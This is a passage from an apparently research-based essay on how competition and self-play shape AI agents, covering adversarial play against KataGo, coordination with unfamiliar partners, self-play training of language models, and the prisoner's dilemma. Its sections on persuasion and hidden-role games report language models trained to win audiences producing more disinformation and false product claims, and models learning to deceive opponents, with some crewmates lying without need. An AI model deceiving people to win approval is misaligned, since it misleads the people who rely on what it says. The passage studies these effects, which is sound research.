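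The nine rounds also show that learning a set of strategies differs from adapting to new ones. After each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in over 95% of games, and it could still beat the older ones. It then lost to rings whose shape differed in ways that people find minor. A person who lost like this would be suspicious of the next ring, but KataGo carries no memory from one game to the next, so it could lose the same way indefinitely. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the program keep learning while it plays. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning never tests the program in unfamiliar ways. Training with a population of agents might help, though they did not try it.

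The adversary's success also fits poorly with the spinning top theory. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. In the layered version of the theory, such a circle can exist only within one layer, so all three players would have to belong to the same layer. The theory could still hold if perfect play is so far above KataGo that the narrow part of the top begins higher than anyone has reached, but it would then give little reason to trust plain self-play in a superhuman program. Czarnecki and colleagues also sampled their strategies from general search programs, so their sample is unlikely to include a weak player trained to beat one particular opponent.

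The result also limits Ngo's claim that an agent benefits from looking further ahead than its rivals. KataGo usually lost to the adversary even when KataGo used ten million search steps and the adversary used 600. Giving the adversary more than 600 steps did not help it.

### When rivals don't reward adaptation

Zero-sum games can reward an agent for not adapting, which makes KataGo's failure to adapt less surprising. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player with an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent. *StratFormer* (2026) notes that the best-known methods for approaching an equilibrium produce superhuman agents that play one fixed strategy against everybody.

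An agent that plays the equilibrium strategy is safe, but it misses chances to exploit weaker opponents. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium strategy earns 0 per round against it, while always playing paper earns ½ − ¼ = ¼. An agent could learn to spot such habits if its training opponents had them. In successful self-play, though, the opponents also approach the equilibrium, so the habits disappear and the agent is no longer rewarded for noticing them. Exploiting a habit is also risky, because the opponent may be faking it.

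*StratFormer* tries to add the missing ability to adapt to opponents. Its network takes a record of the opponent's behavior as input and adjusts its play in response, without any change to its weights.

### Strangers as partners

With a partner, an agent has no such safe strategy, because the right move depends on what the partner will do. For example, two people might have to meet in a town without contacting each other. The town has nine identical cafés, where a meeting is worth 10 points, and one railway station, where it is worth 9. A pair trained together might settle on one café and score 10 every time. But if one of them has to meet someone from another pair that also settled on a café, they will choose the same one only one time in nine and score about 1.1 on average, compared with 9 if both had gone to the station.

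Hanabi, a cooperative card game, has the same problem in a more complicated form. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about which card to play. The best possible score is 25. In self-play, agents develop private codes that a new partner has no way of knowing. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint, which may tell a partner to play the leftmost card, whatever its colour.

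Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, try to prevent such codes by using a game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi. In the café example, the method would shuffle the cafés' names separately for each player during training. Agreeing on "the third café" would stop working, and both players would learn to go to the station. Agents trained this way coordinated better with strangers, including people.

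They were still far better with themselves. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi:

| Partners | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Copies of the same agent | 23.98 |
| Agents from separate runs of the same training | 17.36 |
| A bot that imitates human players | 12.18 |

The Other-Play agents lost about half their score when they played with the imitation bot. *Off-Belief Learning* proposes another method, which starts with a policy that uses no codes. Agents trained this way did better with the bot.

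In the cooking game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and have to avoid blocking each other while they make and serve soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) found that agents from self-play and population training did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a simple model of a human player, they did significantly worse than agents that had trained with such a model. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people. The agents trained with a human model seemed to do better because they adapted to the human's way of playing.

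Training with a population of partners helps only if the population is varied in the right way. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wanted to make tomato soup with an agent whose training partners had all preferred onions. The agent ignored the tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), only an agent trained on deliberately different conventions scored higher with human partners than an expert human did. The result was barely significant (p = 0.045) and came from a single kitchen layout.

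### Teaching agents to work with strangers

More recent research has mostly tried to improve on collecting more partners. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) say that training with varied partners often isn't enough to make an agent reliable with new ones. They block some of the game's states during training, which creates many virtual versions of the game and exposes the agent to a wide range of imperfect partners. Their agents also did well with people.

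*ROTATE* (Wang and Nativi, 2025) uses competition to improve cooperation. A generator creates teammates that expose the agent's weaknesses as a partner, the agent learns to work with them, and the two steps alternate. The method did significantly better than earlier ones with unseen teammates in Overcooked and in a food-collecting game. The generator is similar to AlphaStar's exploiters, so training against a rival can evidently make an agent a better partner. But the agent could work well with unseen teammates because it has trained with more kinds of teammate, without inferring anything about its current one.

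Agents are usually trained to maximize their average reward over all their training partners, which can produce one compromise strategy that suits none of them very well. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) presents a method that instead infers the partner's intentions and chooses a strategy to match. Training for the best average can still produce adaptation if an agent can remember what its partner has done, because the policy with the best average may be one that first works out who the partner is. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports that agents with memory do develop models of their partners, but only when doing so matters.

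Two papers from October 2026 give agents extra help coordinating with unfamiliar partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) considers partners who are sometimes out of sight. Its agent estimates where the partner is and how it tends to behave from their interaction so far. The agent had the highest average score of the methods compared in three games, and a test with people in one of those games supported the result. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) encourages agents to look at the same prominent objects as their partners, which gives them something in common that doesn't depend on conventions learned by training together. This also improved coordination with unknown partners.

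All these methods add something to ordinary self-play, such as different partners, altered environments or a part of the network that models other players. These additions would help much less if self-play alone reliably taught agents to adapt to unfamiliar players.

### Task variety or competition?

The best evidence that agents can adapt to new situations comes from XLand, a simulated 3D world that DeepMind built to generate large numbers of landscapes and games, many with several players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes training successive generations of agents there, each of which started by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The agents became competent at a wide range of games they had not trained on. They could still have been relying on a stock of learned habits rather than adapting, since general habits, such as exploring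 until something useful turns up, would help in many new games.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested adaptation more directly. Its agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), and human players attempted each of 30 new tasks several times in a row. Both improved with practice, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as fast as the humans. With more attempts, AdA did better on over 80% of the test tasks. Its weights did not change between attempts, so it must have used what it remembered from earlier ones, whereas KataGo could not learn from its previous defeat.

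A simple example shows why training on varied tasks would teach agents to adapt. Suppose a reward is placed behind one of two doors at random at the start of each episode and stays there for the agent's ten attempts. An agent that always opens the left door wins 5 times per episode on average. One that remembers the result of its first attempt wins 9.5 times on average, because it can fail only on that attempt. Training therefore rewards adaptation whenever something important varies between episodes and the agent can't see it at the start but has time to discover it and use what it learned.

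None of this requires a rival, but the thing that varies can be a co-player. The arithmetic is the same if a cook who wants either onions or tomatoes replaces the doors. In plain self-play the partner is always a copy of the agent, so the agent has little to learn about it. That would explain why agents that get near-perfect scores together at Hanabi do so badly with strangers. Competition can help by producing more kinds of co-player, as it does in AlphaStar's league and in ROTATE. In social dilemmas, adapting to varied co-players can also lead agents to cooperate.

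XLand varied the landscapes, goals and other players together, so its agents' success doesn't show how much each contributed. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which chooses an environment and an opponent as a pair because the two interact. Measuring the contribution of rivals would require training one group of agents alone on many tasks, another on a few tasks with many rivals, and a third on many tasks with many rivals, then testing all three on new tasks and with new co-players. Task variety alone would probably be enough for the new tasks. But an agent trained that way might still fail to adapt to a partner, for example by adding onions when the partner wants tomato soup, because it would never have had to find out what another player wanted.

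## What does competition teach language models?

Most agents in the experiments so far started with no information about their world. A language model, however, has been trained on much of what people have written about poker, bargaining and lying before its first game. Competition might therefore teach it something new, or only get it to use what it learned from that text. Researchers have tested this by having models play text games against themselves and then giving them exam questions in mathematics and science. Other experiments have trained models to win over customers, voters or fellow players, and measured how this affected the models' honesty.

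### How SPIRAL works

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on three zero-sum games for two players. These were noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker with three cards), and a negotiation in which the players trade resources that each of them values differently. One model plays both sides:

1. The model receives a description of the position and of its role, reasons in writing, and gives its move.
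2. It then receives the new position from the other player's side and replies. This goes on until the game ends.
3. Only then is there a reward, which is 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser, and 0 for both after a draw.
4. The learning algorithm makes everything the winner wrote more likely, including the reasoning, and everything the loser wrote less likely.

Training lasted 400 rounds, and for a model with four billion parameters it took about 25 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

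Step 4 causes trouble if the game favours one side. The first player at noughts and crosses wins more often, so the algorithm would mostly reinforce whatever the first player writes and discourage whatever the second player writes, however well either of them plays. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline, b, for each role in each game. It is a running average of that role's results. After a game with result R, the algorithm computes

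b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

and uses the advantage A in place of the raw result. Suppose the first player's results have averaged 0.4 so far and the second player's −0.4. The next game then counts as follows:

| Result for the player | Advantage for the first player | Advantage for the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.57 | +1.33 |
| Draw | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Loss | −1.33 | −0.57 |

A draw now counts against the first player, who should have done better, and in favour of the second.

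When Liu and colleagues removed the baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank within about 200 rounds from around 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and the model gave bare answers such as "bet". Its score in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. Whether self-play improved or destroyed the model's reasoning therefore depended on a small detail of the training method, much as the later stages of hide-and-seek depended on the batch size.

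### From games to exams

The main test used eight sets of exam questions, six of them in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many subjects. The models saw no such questions during self-play. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning records of play from Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The table gives the average score on the eight sets, in per cent:

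| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, which is surprising because the game uses only three cards.

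Liu and colleagues attribute the result to habits of reasoning that are useful in both games and mathematics. A poker player with a weak hand can list the cases (fold and lose one chip, or call and lose two), and a student can solve an equation by trying n = 0, n = 1 and so on. They used another model, GPT-4.1, to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems need them.

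Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained more than models that had received further training. The first three models in the table are base models and gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the other two gained 2.0 and 1.4. Some of the benefit for base models may therefore come from learning to use abilities they already had.

Before self-play, the base model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. The base model probably did worse than random because it failed to give its moves in the right format. Self-play raised its average win rate across six games from 18.7% to 59.5%. But a version with ordinary instruction training and no self-play won 57.6%, so by this measure self-play helped little more than ordinary training did.

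### Does the opponent have to learn?

If the argument for an autocurriculum is right, a model should learn more from an opponent that improves than from one that stays the same. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained some models against opponents that never changed. The model learned nothing useful from random opponents. Against a fixed copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, but its reasoning scores rose less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that it was exploiting the opponent's habits.

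They also report that the self-play model won 51–52% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, and take this as a sign that its opponent got harder as the model improved. But a model that had stopped improving, or was cycling through the same strategies, would also have won about half its games. The reasoning scores are better evidence that a changing opponent helped.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *MARSHAL*, using a slightly different method. A model trained against a fixed expert at noughts and crosses scored 88 at that game when it moved first, compared with 75 for a self-play model. At Connect Four, which neither had practised, it scored 20 and the self-play model scored 31. A model trained against a fixed expert at Kuhn poker scored zero at every other game.

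However, training against a fixed opponent can still work. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on hidden-role games such as Werewolf, where one team conceals who its members are and the majority has to find them through discussion and votes. Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate winning players, then learned from wins and losses while controlling one player. Frozen copies of Qwen3-4B played its teammates, and Gemma 3 27B, a larger frozen model, played the other side.

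In this second stage, the model's win rate against Gemma rose from 57% to 81% on the three games it trained on and from 40% to 54% on three new ones. It also did better against another model it had never played against. Training in which one model controlled both teams worked about as well at first, but over a longer period it was less stable and helped less with new games.

These gains were not fully reliable either. When He and colleagues repeated the main training run, the win rate on new games rose to 51% after 60 steps and then fell to 38%, slightly below where it had started. Still, the result suggests that the gains depend on how varied the opponent's behaviour is. Several players talking and voting can produce a new situation in every game even if none of them is learning, whereas play against a fixed expert at noughts and crosses soon becomes repetitive.

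### How much comes from the rival?

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check because it measures self-play separately from other things that can improve a model's reasoning. The researchers first had a language model write new zero-sum games. To make sure that each game followed its own rules, they had a second model write the program again from the same description, and they rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different outcomes. This produced 26 new games, which with SPIRAL's three made 29 families and 336 variants.

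Training then had two stages. A small model first learned to imitate Qwen3-32B, the teacher, as it played these games against itself. Afterwards the small model played against its own copy and learned from the results. Li and colleagues compared several versions of the first stage, all with the same amount of data, using 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of changing situations:

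| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating the teacher's moves without its reasoning | 28.8 |
| Imitating the teacher on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitating the teacher on problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitating the teacher on the larger set of games | 62.5 |
| The same, then self-play with SPIRAL's baseline | 62.7 |
| The same, then self-play with GameSmith's baseline | 64.9 |

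The best version gained 19.4 points, 17.0 from imitation and 2.4 from self-play. Imitating the teacher on ordinary problems, without any game, gave 15.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on a stronger model's reasoning. The row without reasoning supports this, although training a model to answer without reasoning could itself do harm.

The other models followed the same pattern. Self-play added 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.9 for Mistral Nemo and 0.3 for GLM-4-9B. For Mistral Nemo, ordinary problems were a better source of data than games by 5.8 points. Games still have a practical advantage, because the program that runs a game also determines who won, whereas people had to supply the right answers to the ordinary problems.

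Self-play after imitation gained little with SPIRAL's baseline because there were now hundreds of variants. A running average for each one goes out of date if the variant seldom comes up. Li and colleagues instead combined two estimates of the result to expect:

b = (Kȳ + 4m) / (K + 4)

Here ȳ is the average result of the K other plays of the same game, from the same side, in the current batch, and m is the result predicted from the game's rules and size, using data from all earlier batches. With five plays of a game, K is 4 and the two estimates count equally, so if ȳ = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. The algorithm also subtracts a rough value for the current position, so a player gets less credit for a win when it was already ahead.

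These results are compatible with SPIRAL's, but they change what we can conclude from SPIRAL. A model that has already imitated a good teacher has less left to gain, so the 2.4-point gain may understate what self-play can do for an untrained model. But a large gain from an untrained start doesn't show that the model needed a rival. It may have needed practice in reasoning at length, which a teacher can also provide.

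The variety of games also mattered. With the amount of play held fixed, imitation on 4 game families gave an average of 59.1, and imitation on 23 gave 63.5. As with the agents in XLand, some of the apparent benefit of competition may come from having many different tasks.

### Games with partners, and marks for reasoning

If rivalry were the active ingredient, cooperative games should help less. Yuan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B by self-play on noughts and crosses, on Kuhn poker, on a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, or on all three. They then gave the models questions in mathematics and science under three conditions. The model worked alone, or as one of several copies that argued against each other in a debate, or as one of several that cooperated on an answer. These are the average scores, in per cent:

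| Training | Alone | In a debate | In a cooperating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Noughts and crosses | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Competitive games helped most in debates, by about a point, as Yuan and colleagues emphasise. They also emphasise that Hanabi, a cooperative game, helped in cooperating teams, but the poker model did exactly as well there, and Hanabi improved scores under all three conditions. Models evidently learn from playing with a partner much of what they learn from playing against a rival.

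In debates with other models, the model trained on all three games also made 11.5% fewer mistakes such as ignoring what another model had said or drifting away from the task. Ngo counts staying on task as part of coherence, so this is a small piece of evidence about agency, though the training mixed competitive and cooperative games.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, start from a weakness in SPIRAL's reward. A model that wins because it remembers that a king beats a queen gets the same credit as one that lists the possibilities and calculates the value of each, but only the second habit is of any use in mathematics. They had GPT-4 read the games and mark the reasoning in two ways. One mark, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far the reasoning would apply outside the game. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and reflects whether the reasoning deepens and adapts to the opponent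 as the game goes on. The advantage becomes

A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Suppose a win has an advantage of 0.6. If the model reasoned only about kings and queens and never developed its thinking, φ and ψ might both be 0, and it would learn nothing from the win. If both were at their maximum values, the advantage would be 0.8.

On the eight sets of questions that SPIRAL used, this method raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 33.1 to 43.3. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL with its official code, the model reached only 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original experiment. This difference is another reason to treat SPIRAL's headline number with caution, though some of it may be chance, since a few of the tests are very small. The 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to the score on that test.

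The success of Feng and colleagues' method is also weaker evidence for the effects of competition than it seems, because part of the reward no longer depends on beating anyone. The ψ mark directly rewards the model for adapting its strategy, so the designers are selecting for a trait of agency themselves instead of relying on competition to select for it.

### What the exams leave out

These benchmarks measure reasoning, but their exam questions give a model no chance to show how far ahead it plans or how strongly it pursues a goal. A model can get much better at algebra without becoming any more likely to finish a project.

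A few of GameSmith's tests come closer to measuring planning, because the model must track objects as people swap them or work out where a series of steps leads. Imitating games improved these scores by 18.9 points. Planning requires this skill, but the tests provide the steps instead of having the model choose them.

The games were also too short to require much foresight. SPIRAL used a discount factor of 1, so the training horizon was the whole game, but each player makes at most five moves in noughts and crosses.

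Of these studies, MARSHAL comes closest to testing models at work, because it put them into systems of several cooperating or debating models, but the task was still to answer a question. Yuan and colleagues suggest training models on simulated software engineering and collaborative research in the future. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their method would work in a world such as Minecraft, where rewards are rare.

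GameSmith's comparison could be extended to agency with little change. Researchers would take copies of one model, each trained differently (by self-play, by imitation on games, or by imitation on ordinary problems), and give them tasks with many steps, such as finding something on a series of websites. They could then apply the measure that Everitt and colleagues used for building block towers to see whether the self-play model used more of its ability when pursuing the goal or just had more ability.

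### Winning over an audience

In SPIRAL's games, the rules determine who wins, whereas sellers and politicians win by persuading people, and a false statement can be persuasive. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined how training models to win by persuasion affects their honesty. The study used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tasks: writing sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

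For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who read both and chose the one they preferred. The model then learned to imitate the winning message and the private reasoning behind it. In a second version, it also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. The models were instructed to stay truthful throughout.

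After training with the second version, the models' messages beat those of the untrained models a little more than half the time. Qwen won 57.5% of the contests on social media and 53.0% in elections, but only 50.5% in sales. Llama won 52.4%, 54.9% and 55.9%. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the original material for several kinds of misconduct. The table shows the share of messages it flagged, in per cent:

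| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

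One trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone, although the description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, although the figure in the article was at least 78.

Most of the changes are for the worse, but modest. El and Zou's summary correctly reports a 188.6% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, which is about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's social media disinformation fell by more than a quarter even though its posts became more popular, so winning doesn't always require more disinformation.

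Qwen's sales pitches are hard to explain if models trade honesty for success. With the simpler version of the training, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five more pitches among the 1,024 products in the test, but the pitches sold no better, with a win rate of 50.1%. Perhaps training a model on its own messages makes it misstate facts more often, whichever messages it copies. Training another model on randomly picked messages would test this.

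The audience was also simulated. El and Zou checked part of the result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive to humans, but not that the false claims persuaded them. The simulated customers only chose between two messages, and nothing happened to a seller who had misled them, whereas a real customer can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone and leave a bad review.

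### Lying as part of the game

In hidden-role games, some players must mislead the others to win. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trained a model to play Werewolf, warns that models could learn sophisticated deception this way, though so far only inside a game. Research by He and colleagues gives a more mixed picture, because it separates the hidden players, who benefit from lying, from the majority, who benefit from the truth.

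On the majority side, training made the model more open. It shared its private information more readily, compared other players' claims with public evidence, and coordinated its votes with its teammates. The share of its votes that fell on a hidden player in the practised games rose from 63% to 82%. On the hidden side, the model learned to avoid discovery by Gemma, its training opponent, but the skill did not carry over to Qwen3.8-27B, a model it had not met:

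| Win rate over all six games (%) | After imitation | After learning from wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side, against Gemma | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Majority side, against the unfamiliar model | 40.8 | 57.2 |
| Hidden side, against Gemma | 51.9 | 74.4 |
| Hidden side, against the unfamiliar model | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The model seems to have learned a general skill at finding the hidden players, but mostly learned to fool one particular opponent. A frozen opponent makes it easy to learn such specific tricks, because it never learns to detect a trick that has worked before. Training against opponents that learn from being fooled might make the model less successful at lying, or teach it lies that work on more opponents.

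Training on wins and losses alone does not always make models better players. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that in Werewolf the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training and then fell to about 0.38. A single reward at the end of a long conversation among several players provides little information about which remark affected the outcome.

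One way around this is to reward the messages themselves. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did so in a game based on Among Us, in which crewmates try to identify an impostor. According to He and colleagues, the training rewarded messages for influencing the other players. Some crewmates lied in their messages even though they had no secret to keep. Naming a player made the others more likely to vote against that player, so a crewmate who already suspected someone could have gained by claiming to know more than it did.

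### Competition or the reward for persuading?

These experiments bear on the argument that competition leads to deception, but they do not isolate its effect. El and Zou's experiment involves hardly any competition in the usual sense, because both messages come from the same model and no rival learns to answer them. If the researchers had instead asked the audience to rate one message at a time and trained the model on the highest-rated ones, the pressure to exaggerate would have been much the same.

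A seller can have the same incentive to exaggerate with or without a rival. Suppose two sellers share 100 customers. If both are honest, or both exaggerate, each gets 50. If only one exaggerates, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. Each seller therefore gains 10 customers by exaggerating, whatever the other does, and the customers end up with two exaggerated pitches. A seller with no rival, whose sales would rise from 50 to 60 if it exaggerated, has the same gain to make.

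A seller content with 45 customers could stay honest indefinitely without a rival, but if a rival exaggerates and the seller drops to 40 customers, it has to respond. People and firms often stop once they have enough, so competition can plausibly make them less honest. A learning algorithm keeps raising its reward as far as it can, whether or not it has a rival. For a language model in training, the reward for persuading is probably the main cause of dishonesty, and a rival matters less than it would for a shopkeeper.

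A rival can even favour honesty if it can expose lies. Suppose an exaggerating seller gets 60 customers if it isn't caught and none if it is, which happens with probability q. It can expect 60(1 − q) customers, compared with 50 if it is as honest as its rival, so exaggerating wins more customers only if q is below one sixth. In Werewolf, training taught the majority players to volunteer information and check claims, even though they compete just as hard as the hidden players and learn from the same reward for winning.

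Researchers could test this by adding a step to El and Zou's experiment. Before the audience chooses, a second model would see the product description and could point out false claims in the first model's pitch. It would earn a reward whenever the audience turned the pitch down. It would also need a penalty for false accusations, since otherwise it would have the same reason to lie as the first model. If misrepresentation fell below the level El and Zou found, more competition would have made the first model more honest.

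## When do learning agents cooperate, and when do they fight?

Two players who meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma will both defect if each tries only to maximize its own payoff. If they expect to meet again, cooperation can be worthwhile for both, because a player that defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Game theory gives an exact condition for when cooperation can be worthwhile. Agents that learn by trial and error often defect even when that condition holds, though researchers have found ways to get them to cooperate. Cooperation can also harm others, as when two shops cooperate to overcharge their customers.

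### How much must the future matter?

The four payoffs are T (the temptation to defect against a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector). Their usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability w, and that the rival punishes forever. It cooperates until the other player defects once, and from then on it always defects. Economists call this strategy grim trigger. Against it, a player that always cooperates can expect

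R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w)

A player that defects gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to

T + wP / (1 − w)

Cooperation pays at least as well as defection if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold for the probability of continuing is 2/4 = 0.5. If the game continues with probability 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 points and defecting 9. If it continues with probability 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25. A discount factor γ has the same effect as the probability of continuing, so in a game that never ends, the threshold applies to γ.

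Sustaining cooperation with a more forgiving rival requires more patience. Tit-for-tat punishes a defection only once, so a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, and earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if w is at least (T − R) / (R − S) = 2/3. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first, so both defect in every round.

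Even when w is high enough to sustain cooperation, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because the best reply to a player that always defects is to defect, however long the game lasts. The repeated game also has infinitely many other equilibria, and which one two agents reach depends on how they learn.

### Why independent learners defect

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents on an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Sustaining cooperation with these payoffs again requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, and the agents' was 0.96, well above that threshold. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After training, the agents scored an average of −1.98 per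 round, close to the −2 they would have scored if both had always defected.

These agents were "naive learners", meaning that each updated its policy as if the other's would stay the same. At the start of training, an agent's choices hardly depend on what its co-player has done, so defecting earns more reward, as it does in a single round, and both agents learn to defect. An agent would have a reason to cooperate if its co-player reciprocated, but neither has learned to do so, and once both are defecting, there is little cooperation to reciprocate.

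### Apples and wolves

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects just by choosing a move, but in most real situations it also has to learn how to do either. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two grid games that require this learning, each played by two independent learners.

In Gathering, the agents collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a rival it hits twice disappears from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in play.

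After 40 million steps of training, the agents were most aggressive where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the rival for a long time. They were much more peaceful where apples were plentiful or removals were short. When training changed how often the agents fired, they almost always fired more.

In Wolfpack, the agents are two wolves chasing prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. A wolf defects by hunting alone. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when they could be farther apart and still earn it. Some found their partner first and then hunted, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

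To check that these games were social dilemmas, the researchers treated agents trained in conditions that encouraged peace as cooperators and agents trained in conditions that encouraged conflict as defectors. They had the agents play each other and put the average scores in a two-by-two payoff table. In Gathering, most of the tables that met the definition of a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got time alone with them. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with games in which an agent had only one of the two usual motives to defect (greed or fear of a defecting partner).

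### Do patience and capacity favour peace?

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves, with these effects:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More aggression | More lone hunting |
| Larger network | More aggression | Less lone hunting |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Less aggression | Less lone hunting |

Longer horizons made the agents less cooperative in both games. The threshold formula might suggest the opposite, but it assumes a co-player whose future cooperation depends on what the agent does now. Without such a co-player, patience only makes delayed rewards more valuable, including the reward for an attack. Suppose an agent gives up one apple now to attack and gains two extra apples 20 steps later. With γ = 0.9, the two apples are worth 2 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.24 now, so the attack isn't worthwhile, but with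 γ = 0.99 they are worth about 1.64, so it is. Where apples were very plentiful, even patient agents left each other alone, because one agent couldn't have collected them all anyway.

In both games, the larger network learned more of whichever behaviour was harder. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but aiming a beam at the rival takes skill, so larger networks were more aggressive. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy but hunting together requires coordination, so larger networks cooperated more. Intelligence had a similarly mixed effect on cooperation in McNally and colleagues' simulated evolution.

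So if competition makes agents look further ahead, as Ngo expects, they may fight more. But these agents were very small networks, by default with two layers of 32 units, and neither agent reasoned about how the other was learning. Leibo and colleagues say their model covers only the part of cooperation that comes from habit, not conscious deliberation. An agent that could foresee retaliation might behave differently.

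### Shaping the other agent's learning

Foerster and colleagues gave their agents some of this foresight by changing the learning rule. In their method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), an agent accounts for how its own policy will affect what the other agent learns next.

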